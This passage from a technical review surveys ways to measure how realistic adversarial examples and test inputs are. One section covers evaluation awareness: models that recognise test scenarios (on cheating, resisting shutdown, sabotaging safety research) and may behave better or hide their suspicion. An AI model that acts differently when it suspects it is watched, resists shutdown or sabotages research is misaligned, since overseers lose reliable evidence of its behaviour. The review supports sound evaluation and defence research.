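where H is the average of −log p over the training data. They resample held-out real data to find how large the statistic normally gets, and flag anything beyond that. The test can take a single input or a batch. For a single Gaussian record, the statistic is half the gap between its squared distance from the mean and the number of dimensions. The mean scores 50 in 100 dimensions, about seven times the usual variation among real records.

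This test detected several of the foreign collections that plain likelihood had missed, but its success on the same pair of collections varied drastically between generative models. It also reduces each input to one number, which very different inputs can share. For example, a record with one column 10 standard deviations from its mean and the other 99 at their means has a squared distance of 100. The typicality test gives this record a perfect score and MD also passes it, although a check of each column would reject it.

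### Comparing whole sets

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) asks how far the average of some function can differ between two sets. If the two sets come from one distribution, every function has about the same average on both. MMD is the largest difference that any function in a chosen family of smooth functions can produce. In practice, an evaluator picks a kernel k(a, b), which measures the similarity of two inputs, and computes:

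MMD² = average k within set A + average k within set B − 2 × average k between A and B

In a one-column example, the real values are 0 and 2 and the altered values are both 1. The similarity between two values is k(a, b) = e^(−(a − b)²/2), which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they separate. Counting each value's similarity to itself, the average is 0.568 within the real set, 1 within the altered set and 0.607 between them. MMD² is 0.568 + 1 − 1.213 = 0.355, so MMD is about 0.60. The sets have the same mean, but MMD is above 0 because the altered values have moved into the gap between the real ones.

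The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common score for image generators, passes both sets through an image classifier called Inception and compares the features it computes. With means μ and covariance matrices Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

For a single feature, FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. It therefore shares MD's weakness with clusters. If half the real values are 0 and half are 2, a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 gets a perfect FID of 0, even though most of its values fall in the gap. Like LPIPS, FID relies on a network that adversarial examples can fool.

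A classifier two-sample test trains a new classifier to separate real inputs from altered ones and measures its accuracy on examples it has not seen. With 1,000 such examples, half of each kind, accuracy above about 52.6% would be unlikely by chance. The test adapts to whatever differences exist, including trivial ones. If real incomes are whole dollars and altered incomes have stray decimals, accuracy will be close to 100%, so the evaluator should round the incomes first. Accuracy near 50% may only mean that the classifier was too weak or had too few training examples.

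### A good set with bad members, and the reverse

A set can match the data closely even if some of its members are absurd. Suppose 95% of an attack's records follow the real distribution exactly and 5% describe impossible people. MMD is then 5% of what it would be if every record were impossible. Even the best possible classifier would reach only 52.5% accuracy, since it could identify the impossible records but could not tell the rest from real ones. With 1,000 test examples, it would fall short of the 52.6% cut-off about half the time.

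The reverse happens when an attack turns every record into the same ordinary customer. Each record passes any test of single inputs, but a thousand identical customers don't resemble the bank's real applicants as a group. An analyst who monitors all the applications would quickly notice this, though a loan officer who sees only one form would not.

Generators of synthetic data face a related trade-off between fidelity to real data and coverage of its full variety. In *Latent Diffusion for Internet of Things Attack Data Generation in Intrusion Detection*, Sánchez-Carballo, Melgarejo-Meseguer and Rojo-Álvarez (2026) generated records of malicious network traffic to train detectors and scored them on several measures, including how easily they could be told apart from real records. For some kinds of traffic, greater fidelity came with less coverage. A single score for the whole set would not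 show which of the two had declined.

### An early test on batches

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) uses MMD to test whether adversarial examples come from a different distribution than real data. The data were handwritten digits (MNIST), Android apps (DREBIN) and medical measurements (MicroRNA). For each batch size, the paper compares adversarial and real samples 200 times, using 10,000 resamplings to judge whether each difference could be due to chance. The table gives the smallest batch size at which a difference was detected in all 200 comparisons.

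| Data | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | Not detected at 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | – | 50 |

JSMA changes a few influential entries of the input. The SVM attack shifts inputs to fool a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with a flat boundary. The decision-tree attack changed only about one pixel per digit, which explains why the test missed it. The test wrongly rejected about 5% of real batches, the intended error rate.

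These small batches consisted entirely of adversarial examples. If only a tenth of the inputs were adversarial, MMD would be a tenth as large, and by a rough calculation the test would need 100 times as many inputs, or 5,000 instead of 50. The test also can't identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial, as Grosse and colleagues point out.

A shift in distribution doesn't necessarily indicate an attack. In sets of 1,000 digits, MMD was 0.105 for unaltered images, 0.603 for FGSM with ε = 0.275, and 1.021 for images that Grosse and colleagues had only blurred. Some of the attacks were also easy to detect, because DREBIN's features are all 0 or 1 and FGSM gives them fractional values that a one-line check would reject.

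### Counting only undetected successes in text

For attacks on text, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *DA3*, defined the non-detectable attack success rate (NASR), the share of attempts that fool the model and also get past a given detector:

NASR = 1 − (failed attempts + detected successes) / all attempts

NASR counts both outcomes on the same sentence, so it avoids the problem with IDSR, which multiplies two rates. The published success rates cover only sentences that the model classified correctly before the attack.

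Wang and colleagues used two detectors. One flags a sentence if the model's confidence in its answer is low, and the other flags it if the model's internal representation of the sentence has a large Mahalanobis distance (MD) from the training data. The table gives some of their results for attacks on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they had trained as classifiers.

| Attack | Task and model | Ordinary success | Undetected by confidence | Undetected by MD |
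|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Paraphrases, RoBERTa | 94.6% | 35.5% | 94.6% |
| BERT-Attack | Paraphrases, RoBERTa | 97.3% | 35.0% | 97.0% |
| DA3 | Paraphrases, RoBERTa | 99.5% | 50.3% | 99.5% |
| TextFooler | Film reviews, BERT | 95.2% | 53.5% | 91.9% |
| TextFooler | Grammar, BERT | 97.6% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| A2T | Entailment, BERT | 88.1% | 62.7% | 25.9% |

The fall depends heavily on the detector. Excluding low-confidence examples removed more than half of TextFooler's successes on paraphrases, while MD removed none. For A2T, another word-substitution attack, MD removed far more than the confidence filter did. A high NASR under one detector is therefore weak evidence of a high NASR under another.

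Low confidence is also a doubtful sign of implausible text. Word-substitution attacks typically stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves the model with low confidence in its wrong answer even if the altered sentence is fluent. Genuine but ambiguous sentences can also produce low confidence.

The detectors' false positive rates are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues say they set each threshold at a 99% false positive rate on the training data. Taken literally, this would flag nearly every genuine sentence, so they probably meant a threshold that 99% of training sentences pass. Even then, models tend to be more confident about sentences they trained on than about new ones, so the confidence detector may flag well over 1% of new genuine sentences. Reporting how often it flags unaltered test sentences would show whether it does.

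### Scoring the realism of test prompts

Researchers who test language models also need realistic inputs. They invent scenarios to find out, for instance, whether a model would cheat on a programming task, but a model that recognises the scenario as a test may behave better than it would in real use. There is no original prompt to compare with the invented one, so researchers can't measure the size of a change and have to judge the scenario by its plausibility alone.

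One approach scores individual prompts using the model's internal activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to separate test prompts from real use. Across four collections of prompts designed to study deception, the probe classed 37% to 100% as test-like.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used the realism win rate, which resembles a classifier two-sample test with a language model as the classifier. The model sees a transcript of a test beside a transcript of real use and tries to pick out the test. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks wrongly, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. The tests came from Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and simulates the software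 that another model operates. Giving Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

The win rate depends on which real transcripts the evaluator uses for comparison. When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with each other, the judge tended to label conversations about harmful subjects as the tests. A low win rate can therefore mean that a scenario is unusual, even if nothing in it looks fake. In one scenario, where the model could resist being shut down, the win rate was near 0% even with the genuine materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials as well raised it only to 19.3%.

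Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated the realism of the task from that of the simulated surroundings. They re-ran ordinary programming tasks from real sessions in their own simulation, and the best model identified the simulated version only 62% of the time. But when the task gave an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model they tested this way found the transcripts more test-like than real sessions.

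Tests can also get realistic surroundings by starting from a real session. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real programming sessions partway through and had a model write the user's next messages. These tests had a win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the real sessions they came from and 0.29 for tests built from scratch. The real sessions' rate shows how genuine material scores with this judge, so it is a better baseline for the 0.42 than 0.50 is.

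The close match could also arise because each test transcript includes the genuine opening, which may be convincing enough that the judge misses an artificial ending. The 90 tests also came from only ten sessions, and 92% of the variation in their scores was between sessions. Scoring only the new messages would be a harder test.

### Keeping the judge independent

Anyone who knows which test will judge an example can optimise the example to pass it, even if this doesn't make it more realistic. Grosse and colleagues also trained classifiers with an extra class for adversarial examples, and they acknowledge in a footnote that later optimisation-based attacks defeated their approach. A metric is therefore most informative about attacks that were not used to design it and were not optimised to score well on it.

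The DA3 attack is trained to produce examples with high confidence and a low MD, the two quantities that define its NASR metric, so its lead on that metric is weak evidence of realism. Human ratings are better evidence because the attack did not train on them. On film reviews, three people gave the altered sentences 4.12 out of 5 for grammar, compared with 4.37 for the originals. They also judged that DA3 preserved meaning slightly better than TextFooler did (0.71 versus 0.66 out of 1), although this comparison covers only 50 pairs of sentences.

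The same concern applies to test prompts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the model under test criticise each simulated message and choose the most realistic version. The win rate rose for all four models they tested, from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. But another copy of the same model judged the results, so some of the gain may be specific to how that model judges realism.

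In a comparison with longer tests, Ahlqvist and colleagues selected the most realistic attempt using one set of real transcripts and scored it against another. This keeps a test from scoring well just by matching particular transcripts, but the judge's biases remain. Using a different model or a human as the judge would address those. According to two other models that read the transcripts, the models under test also said less often that they suspected a test, which is another independent sign of progress.

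Even that sign could mislead if researchers optimised for it directly. Anthropic revised its test scenarios by hand to reduce how often models said they were being tested. It expected unspoken suspicion to fall as well, but had no concrete evidence of how much. A model that has stopped mentioning its suspicions may still have them, so researchers need to check the revised scenarios with a measure they did not use to make the revisions.

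## Domain rules, true labels and human judgement

An altered record can pass every test of distributional fit and still break a basic rule of its domain. It can also look ordinary because the attack has turned it into a typical member of another class, in which case the model's new prediction may be right. A good statistical score also doesn't show whether a person would believe the record.

### Typical columns, impossible rows

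In *Repurposing Image Diffusion Models for Adversarial Synthetic Structured Data*, Arthur and Schwartz (2026) generated synthetic census records using the unchanged network design behind Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They trained the network on the Adult dataset, turning each record into a picture of 10 by 11 pixels, one for each encoded value. The network learned to generate new pictures that decode into records. Networks of this kind relate neighbouring pixels most easily, so Arthur and Schwartz tried three layouts: an arbitrary order, one that placed correlated columns together, and one arranged by meaning, such as sex beside family relationship.

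The software package SDMetrics scored 5,000 generated records per layout by comparing each column's distribution and each pair of columns' correlation with those in the real data. A separate script checked for logical errors.

| | Arbitrary | Correlated columns together | Arranged by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall fidelity score | 82.0% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Records with a logical error | 70.1% | 14.2% | 11.7% |
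| Female "husbands" | 10.3% | 12.6% | 7.6% |
| Male "wives" | 2.0% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| Negative capital gain or loss | 58.6% | 0% | 0% |

The layout with the highest fidelity did not have the fewest broken records. The large drop in errors had little to do with layout and came mostly from Arthur and Schwartz rescaling the capital-gains column in the last two versions, which removed the negative values. Conflicts between sex and relationship hardly changed, at 12.3%, 13.9% and 11.4%.

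The fidelity score misses these conflicts because it averages over all pairs of columns. Adult has 15 columns, including the income label, and they form 105 pairs, so even a score of zero for sex and relationship would lower the average by less than one percentage point. In the layout with the best fidelity score, 29% of the records marked "husband" were also marked "female". That is close to the share of women in Adult, about a third, so the network had learned little about the link between sex and relationship.

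The generator created these records from scratch and was not designed to fool a particular classifier, so the error rates do not apply to attacks. They do show that thousands of impossible records received good scores in the audit. The rules are also specific to the data source. Under the 1994 US census categories, a husband was male, but a modern form might allow other combinations.

### Three kinds of rule

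*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that proposed attacks on tabular data, and sorted domain rules into three kinds. For example, an applicant might be married, born in 1984 and earning $62,000, with a mortgage of $30,000, card debt of $5,000 and total debt of $35,000.

| Constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it | Usual way to enforce it | Studies that handled it |
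|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutability | The attacker changes only what they control | The birth year in the bank's own files becomes 1974 | Leave the column out of the search | 33 |
| Structural | Every value has a legal type and range | Marital status becomes 0.7 married and 0.3 single | Clip or round the value | 38 |
| Inter-feature | Related columns agree | The mortgage falls to $20,000 but total debt stays at $35,000 | Recompute the total, penalise the error or use a constraint solver | 28 |

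Mutability rules limit which features an attacker can change. An outlier test can't detect a breach of these rules, because a birth year changed from 1984 to 1974 is still ordinary. Some outlier tests also miss broken sums. If total debt always equals mortgage plus card debt, the data have no variance in the direction that would break the sum, as with one-hot columns, so a Mahalanobis distance (MD) that uses a pseudo-inverse doesn't measure the error.

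The review reports that 13 studies handled all three kinds, but this conflicts with its other counts. It says 44 studies handled at least one kind and ten of these handled only one. Given those counts, the totals in the table add up only if between 21 and 23 studies handled all three, which is still less than half of the 53 studies.

Thirteen studies tried to keep related columns consistent without writing the rules down, most often with a generative model. The census records suggest this is risky, and the review cites a stronger result from Stoian and colleagues, who found that up to 99% of the records from some generators broke a rule.

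### Attacks that obey the rules

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is a benchmark built around explicit rules. Its five datasets range from malware files, with seven rules for 24,222 features, to network traffic, with 360 rules for 756 features. In the phishing data, for example, a hostname can't be longer than the web address that contains it, and an address that includes "http" must also include a slash. In the credit data, 19 columns that the lender controls must stay fixed.

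The benchmark uses CAA, the attack that Djilani and colleagues later ran against tabular foundation models. CAA starts with CAPGD, a version of PGD that subtracts a penalty for broken rules from the loss it maximises. If debt may not exceed income, the penalty can be max(0, debt − income). This is zero for a valid record, and its gradient gives a direction for repairing an invalid one. If a rule requires a total to equal the sum of other features, CAPGD recomputes the total.

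If CAPGD fails, CAA switches to MOEVA, an evolutionary search. MOEVA generates 100 new candidates in each of 100 rounds and favours those that fool the model, stay close to the original and break few rules. It needs no gradient, so it can handle rules that are poorly expressed as a penalty.

TabularBench attacks only records that the model classified correctly. If the final record breaks a rule, the benchmark restores the original and counts the attack as a failure. This is stricter than AURORA, which penalises invalid values only beyond a distance threshold.

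Testing models with attacks that ignore the domain rules can mislead anyone choosing between them. Among models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignored the rules and robustness to attacks that obeyed them. Clean accuracy was no better a guide to robustness. On the credit data, the models TabTransformer and STG had similar accuracy before the attack, at 69.5% and 66.4%, but CAA reduced TabTransformer's accuracy to 7.9% and STG's only to 53.6%.

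When invalid records count as failures, the result also depends on how well the attack can satisfy the rules. On malware, CAA lowered no model's accuracy by more than two percentage points, and Simonetto and colleagues call these models completely robust. An equally likely explanation is that CAA could not find valid changes among 24,222 features, most of which appear in every rule. AIMED, which edits the malware files themselves, got about 24% of files past a different detector.

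### Valid but unusual records

A record can obey every rule and still be very unlikely. TabularBench sets the legal range of each credit column from the lowest and highest values in about 915,000 training records, so a single applicant with an extraordinary income makes that income legal for everyone. The rules also don't account for how often values occur together unless someone has written a rule for that combination.

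For instance, an applicant whose income is one standard deviation above the mean and whose debt is one standard deviation below the mean can fall within the allowed range for both and owe far less than they earn. If income and debt are strongly correlated, as in the earlier loan example, the record's MD is still well beyond the outlier cut-off.

TabularBench's default L2 budget of 0.5 still allows large changes to a record. If each column runs from 0 to 1, an attack can move one column by half its range, or four columns by a quarter of theirs. A rule check and an outlier test therefore catch different records, and an evaluator who runs both should report how many records fail each one.

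### When the new prediction is correct

An attack counts as successful if the model's answer no longer matches the original label. That makes sense only if the original label is still true, and the review found just six studies that tried to ensure this. In its example, an attack changes an applicant from employed to unemployed, and the model rejects the application, which may be the right decision even though only one column has changed.

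In a simplified loan example, a plausible record can make the problem worse. Suppose a bank reduces each application to one score for financial strength. Scores follow a bell curve centred on −2 among applicants who will default and on 2 among those who will repay. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the groups are the same size. The odds of repayment at score x are then e^(4x) to 1, so the best cut-off is 0. The bank's model sets the cut-off too low and approves everyone above −0.5.

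An attack starts with an applicant at −2 who would default and whom the model rejects. The table compares two points where the attack could end.

| Altered score | Real applicants with this score who repay | How common the score is | Is approval an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 17% | Baseline | Usually |
| 2 | 99.97% | Three times the baseline | Almost never |

Both results count as successes, and the second scores higher on a density-based test, but only the first exposes the misplaced cut-off. An attack that moves records into the middle of the opposite class can therefore have a high success rate and a high in-distribution success rate (IDSR) while finding almost no classifier mistakes. The definition by Stutz and colleagues excludes such cases because it requires the original label to remain the most probable one. Applying this definition requires the true probabilities, which are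 known here only because the example is invented.

The table also assumes that the altered score is true. If the applicant lied, they will probably still default, and the bank will lose money on the loan. A model given only the form can't avoid this mistake, because nearly everyone who submits such a form repays, so the bank needs to verify incomes. Retraining the model would help only if so many applicants lied that a score of 2 stopped predicting repayment.

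Some researchers reject the requirement that an adversarial example keep its true label. According to the review, Kireev and colleagues argue that a threat is real whenever an attacker achieves their goal with a feasible record, even if the true label changes. This is a reasonable way to estimate a bank's losses, but not to count a model's mistakes.

### Checking a label that nobody can read

Tramèr and colleagues could ask people what an altered digit now showed, but nobody can tell from a loan application whether the applicant will repay. A lender finds out years later for a real customer, and can never find out for a record that an attack generated.

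The studies reviewed by Dyrmishi and colleagues used several substitutes. Some left the columns most closely tied to the label unchanged, which helps preserve the label but hides any errors in how the model uses those columns. Others kept each value within the range seen in the original class, which is a weak restriction in the loan example. Among 1,000 applicants who default, the scores would run from about −5.2 to 1.2, so the check would allow a score of 1, even though 98% of applicants with that score repay.

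In some domains, researchers can directly test whether an alteration changed the true label. They can run an altered malware file to see whether it still does harm, or create artificial data in which a formula sets the label. For loans, they can instead check what happened to the real applicants most similar to the altered one, or apply a second classifier trained on different records. If either method favours the model's new label, the attack's success is doubtful. Both methods are least reliable when few real records resemble the altered one, and attacks often produce such records.

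*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) shows that a second model can also be fooled. Many text attacks use a similarity model to check that a change has kept the meaning. In one example, a classifier had to decide whether "Two men are sitting down" follows from a description of two bearded men sitting side by side. The altered version was "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly changed its answer to "contradiction". The similarity model still accepted the change, so the usual procedure would have recorded the classifier's correct answer as a mistake.

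Morris attacked two similarity models by replacing at least three words with their opposites, and compared the results with ordinary synonym attacks on nine classifiers. At any similarity threshold, the synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often. This suggests that most recorded successes are real errors by the classifier, but the comparison is rough because many words have synonyms but no clear opposite, which makes the attack on the similarity models harder. Two opposites can also cancel out, as in a published example that replaces "please those who love" with "displease those who hate", which means nearly the same thing.

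The choice of similarity model mattered too. The Universal Sentence Encoder was harder to fool than BERTScore in all nine comparisons, even though BERTScore had agreed better with people's ratings of machine translations. A model that agrees with people on ordinary text evidently may not be a good check on adversarial text.

### What readers notice

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine attacks that replace words in film and business reviews. Every altered review had caused a classifier to mislabel it as positive or negative. The 378 participants each began with five altered and five unaltered reviews, shown one at a time. They labelled each review positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

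Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. They therefore disagreed with the label on about 28% of altered reviews, but they also disagreed on about 11% of unaltered ones. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of how often the attacks changed or obscured the meaning.

| Attack | Altered reviews given the original label |
|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% |
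| CLARE | 55.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| FGA | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| IGA | 87.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, so readers could barely tell the original opinion from the text BAE and CLARE produced. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack all use a language model to suggest replacement words that fit the sentence, and "terrible" fits almost anywhere "wonderful" does. As in the loan example, a replacement can be plausible because it belongs to the other class.

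Participants marked 60.3% of the altered reviews as computer-altered. Like an outlier rate, this figure means little without the share of unaltered reviews they also flagged, since someone guessing at random would flag about half of all reviews. Participants also knew that a program had altered some of the texts, and people reading reviews in daily life aren't looking for such alterations.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the attacks are impractical where people read the text. That conclusion is too strong for an attacker who posts thousands of altered reviews, since nearly 40% of those tested escaped suspicion, which could be enough.

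### What viewers notice

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, studied attacks that alter photographs without a norm limit on the pixel changes. Three of them (SemAdv, cAdv and NCF) change colours, and three (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA) use diffusion models to redraw part or all of the picture. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 photographs altered by a single attack, in random order. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to 2 ("definitely real").

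| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

These scores show how strongly people suspected, on average, that a picture had been altered, not the share of altered pictures they spotted. For five of the six attacks, altered pictures scored below −1 ("probably modified") on average. Participants did not compare each picture with its original, so the study measures how plausible the pictures look to people, although Fazlija and colleagues call this imperceptibility.

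They used an equivalence test to decide whether an attack passed. This test requires evidence that two averages are close, in this case within 0.2 points. An ordinary significance test checks for a difference, and a small study can miss one that exists. All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failing does not alone prove that people can see a difference, but the smallest gap was more than five times the permitted margin.

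The study's conditions made the edits easier to detect. Participants had passed a colour-vision test and studied examples of edited pictures, so they knew what to look for. The edits also had to fool a classifier trained to resist norm-bounded attacks, which probably required larger changes than fooling an ordinary classifier. Casual viewers of attacks on weaker classifiers might notice much less.

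Automated scores ranked the attacks very differently than people did. On a version of the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) that uses a newer image network, NCF had the best score, 147, and AdvPP had the worst, 1,865, the reverse of the human ranking. Fazlija and colleagues treat this as a failure of the metric, but sample size probably explains much of it. NCF produced about 2,700 successful pictures and AdvPP only 241, which is fewer than the number of features the network computes. With so few pictures, the covariance estimate is very poor and AdvPP's distance comes out too large.

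Scores for individual pictures avoid that problem, but they did little better. Fazlija and colleagues compared human ratings with 15 measures of how much a picture differs from its original, including LPIPS and the structural similarity index (SSIM). The best measure for each attack had a rank correlation with the ratings of only 0.10 to 0.27 for five attacks, and 0.46 for SemAdv. Laidlaw and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.94 for LPIPS, but they compared averages over whole attacks, and their participants saw both the original and the altered picture.

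### Who or what the example must convince

Arthur and Schwartz distinguish statistical realism, which content has if it passes automated checks on columns and correlations, from perceptual realism, which it has if it passes a person's inspection. They would judge tables by statistical realism, and pictures, sound and video by perceptual realism.

The distinction is useful, but the type of data doesn't determine which standard applies, because a loan officer may read a table row and a picture may go only to an automated filter. The generated census records scored well on SDMetrics, but a person who read the rows would soon find a woman listed as a husband. Altered photographs can also pass a machine's check and fail a person's. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, rated only 29% of AdvPP's pictures as modified, while people on average leaned towards calling them modified. Newer models may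 detect more of the changes.

People also may not see the data the model uses. The review cites Gressel and colleagues, who argue that researchers should judge plausibility on the original object, before software turns it into columns. The victim of a phishing site sees a web page, not the 63 numbers that a detector computes from it. The page could be convincing or unconvincing whether those numbers look bizarre or ordinary.

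Many inputs have to pass several checks. A loan application may go through a script that verifies its totals, an outlier detector, the model and a loan officer. The relevant figure is the share of attempts that pass all of them. Multiplying the separate pass rates can give the wrong answer, as it can with IDSR, because the same records may fail more than one check.

An attacker who wants volume has an easier task. Arthur and Schwartz imagine someone who floods a dataset with false records to corrupt whatever people later build from it. This attacker could run the same rule check first, delete the 12% of records with logical errors and submit the other 88%.

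There is little evidence about how human inspectors judge altered tabular data. Simonetto and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had not tested the proposed measures of imperceptibility for such data against human judgement, or compared them with one another. A suitable study would give loan officers a mixture of real and altered applications, without the originals, and ask which ones they would query. It would report how often they queried each kind, and whether the queried records were those with a large Mahalanobis distance.
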